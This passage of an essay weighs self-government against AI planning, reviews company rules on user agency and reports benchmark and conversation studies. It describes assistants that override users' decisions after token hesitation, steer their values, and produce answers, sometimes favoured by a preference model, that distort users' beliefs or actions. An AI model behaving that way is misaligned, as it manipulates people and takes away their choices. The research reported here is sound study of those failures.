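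The philosopher John Tasioulas gives a reason to accept some loss of coordination. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he criticises the tendency to treat AI ethics as optimising the satisfaction of preferences. He emphasises instead that there are many values, which no single scale can capture, that the procedure by which people reach a result matters as well as the result, and that people have reason to take part in decisions, individually and together. A defendant, for instance, might reasonably want a human judge who can take responsibility for the sentence, even if a machine would pass the same one. On this view, a city that let residents run their own housing associations would gain something that its welfare figures didn't measure.

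Self-government of this kind can work without a central planner. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to have. It was clear who could use the resource, and the rules suited local conditions. Most users could help change the rules. Monitors answered to the users, penalties began small, and people could settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Governments respected the users' right to organise, and larger systems were built in layers from smaller ones. Farmers around Valencia in Spain, for example, still take irrigation disputes to a court of elected farmers that meets outside the cathedral on Thursdays and decides on the spot.

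Michael Cox and colleagues (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found Ostrom's principles well supported. But few of the communities studied resembled a city of 100,000 with an AI planner. Unlike farmers, who can see when a neighbour takes too much water, residents can't see whether an algorithm has favoured someone else's housing application. Applying the principles here would mean giving housing associations their own auditors and letting each one change its allocation rules within limits the city sets.

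This would also protect the residents if they stop checking how well they are governed. A single planner might then go wrong without anyone noticing, but if twenty associations use different rules, the residents of one can see that people do better in another. The advantage disappears if all twenty buy the same AI system.

### What AI companies tell their systems to do

No AI system runs a city yet, but more than a billion people use AI, and the companies behind the main assistants publish rules about users' autonomy. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency as one of five values, along with faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to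 Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Some of the rules come close to Koralus's proposal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for help comparing job offers. The model can take account of an earlier remark that the user wants predictable hours, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. A planner that followed this rule could not assign the nurse a post based on inferences it had hidden from her.

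It is hard to respect a person who wants conflicting things at different times. In one example, a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should check first, then order the cake if the user still wants it despite the earlier instruction. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. Wall's point that people have an interest in closing off some of their own options supports him, but OpenAI's rule protects those who have sincerely changed their minds.

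OpenAI also rejects the idea of a model that acts as a benevolent planner. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to decide whether to obey an instruction by judging its benefit to society, it would be settling moral questions for a vast number of people. But OpenAI still writes the rules, and users can direct the model only within limits that OpenAI and the developers of each application have set.

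Anthropic takes a similar position on individual choices in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If their plan is legal but dangerous, Claude may express concern but should leave the decision to them. It should also care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude shouldn't simply give them the answer.

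These rules give users more freedom, though a user who ignores good advice may be worse off. They do much less for joint self-rule. Lawfare describes the values in Anthropic's constitution as those of Western, educated, rich and democratic societies, centred on the autonomous individual, and notes that the company chose them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who should have the standing to define the flourishing an AI system is meant to promote: individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions. At present, companies mostly define it, although users who dislike one company's rules can switch to another. Switching becomes harder once an assistant holds years of a person's records and plans.

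### What the assistants do

A company's rules describe how it wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully follow the updated guidelines. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for six kinds of behaviour that they think support agency. They used 500 simulated requests for each kind of behaviour, and another AI model scored the answers by deducting points for faults on a fixed list.

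| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Accepting the user's values instead of steering them towards others | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | 40% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% |
| Encouraging learning | 34% |
| Keeping social boundaries | 33% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24% |

In the test about values, a simulated user might have to choose between money and palindromes, which they care about a great deal. A good answer helps according to the user's own values. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this test, scoring 25%. They did best at leaving important decisions to the user, scoring 60%, compared with 18% for xAI's models. Typically, a model's answer expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do anyway.

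The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from August 2025, so the scores don't describe today's assistants, and the changes over time are more informative. The latest models asked clarifying questions far more often than most of the older ones, scoring 62% to 81%. But Anthropic's scores for keeping social boundaries fell from around 90% for its Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4. Support for agency evidently doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable.

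The scores also depend on a debatable idea of agency. A model loses points if it makes an important decision for a user who has asked it to, even though some people have good reasons to delegate. The 468 people who rated a sample of the answers often disagreed with one another. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore advise developers not to treat the scores as a target.

Real conversations give a better idea of how often people hand over judgements that matter to them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Anthropic's consumer service. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They don't count all deference or loss of skill as harmful. For example, someone who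 uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where they want.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the model's words unchanged. Some later regretted it and felt that the messages hadn't really come from them.

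Most of these figures measure risk rather than harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does next. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user's beliefs had actually been distorted, and in 0.018% that their actions had. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to report it. Moderate and severe risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users rated, but the kinds of people who gave ratings may also have changed.

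Users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe risks. A model that Anthropic trained to predict which answers people prefer, and to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones, also sometimes chose the riskier answer. These findings are a problem for any procedure that relies on immediate approval, including a vote right after people try a new rule. People may like being told what to do, or may not yet know how the advice will turn out. A city could ask them again six months later, including those who have stopped using the system.
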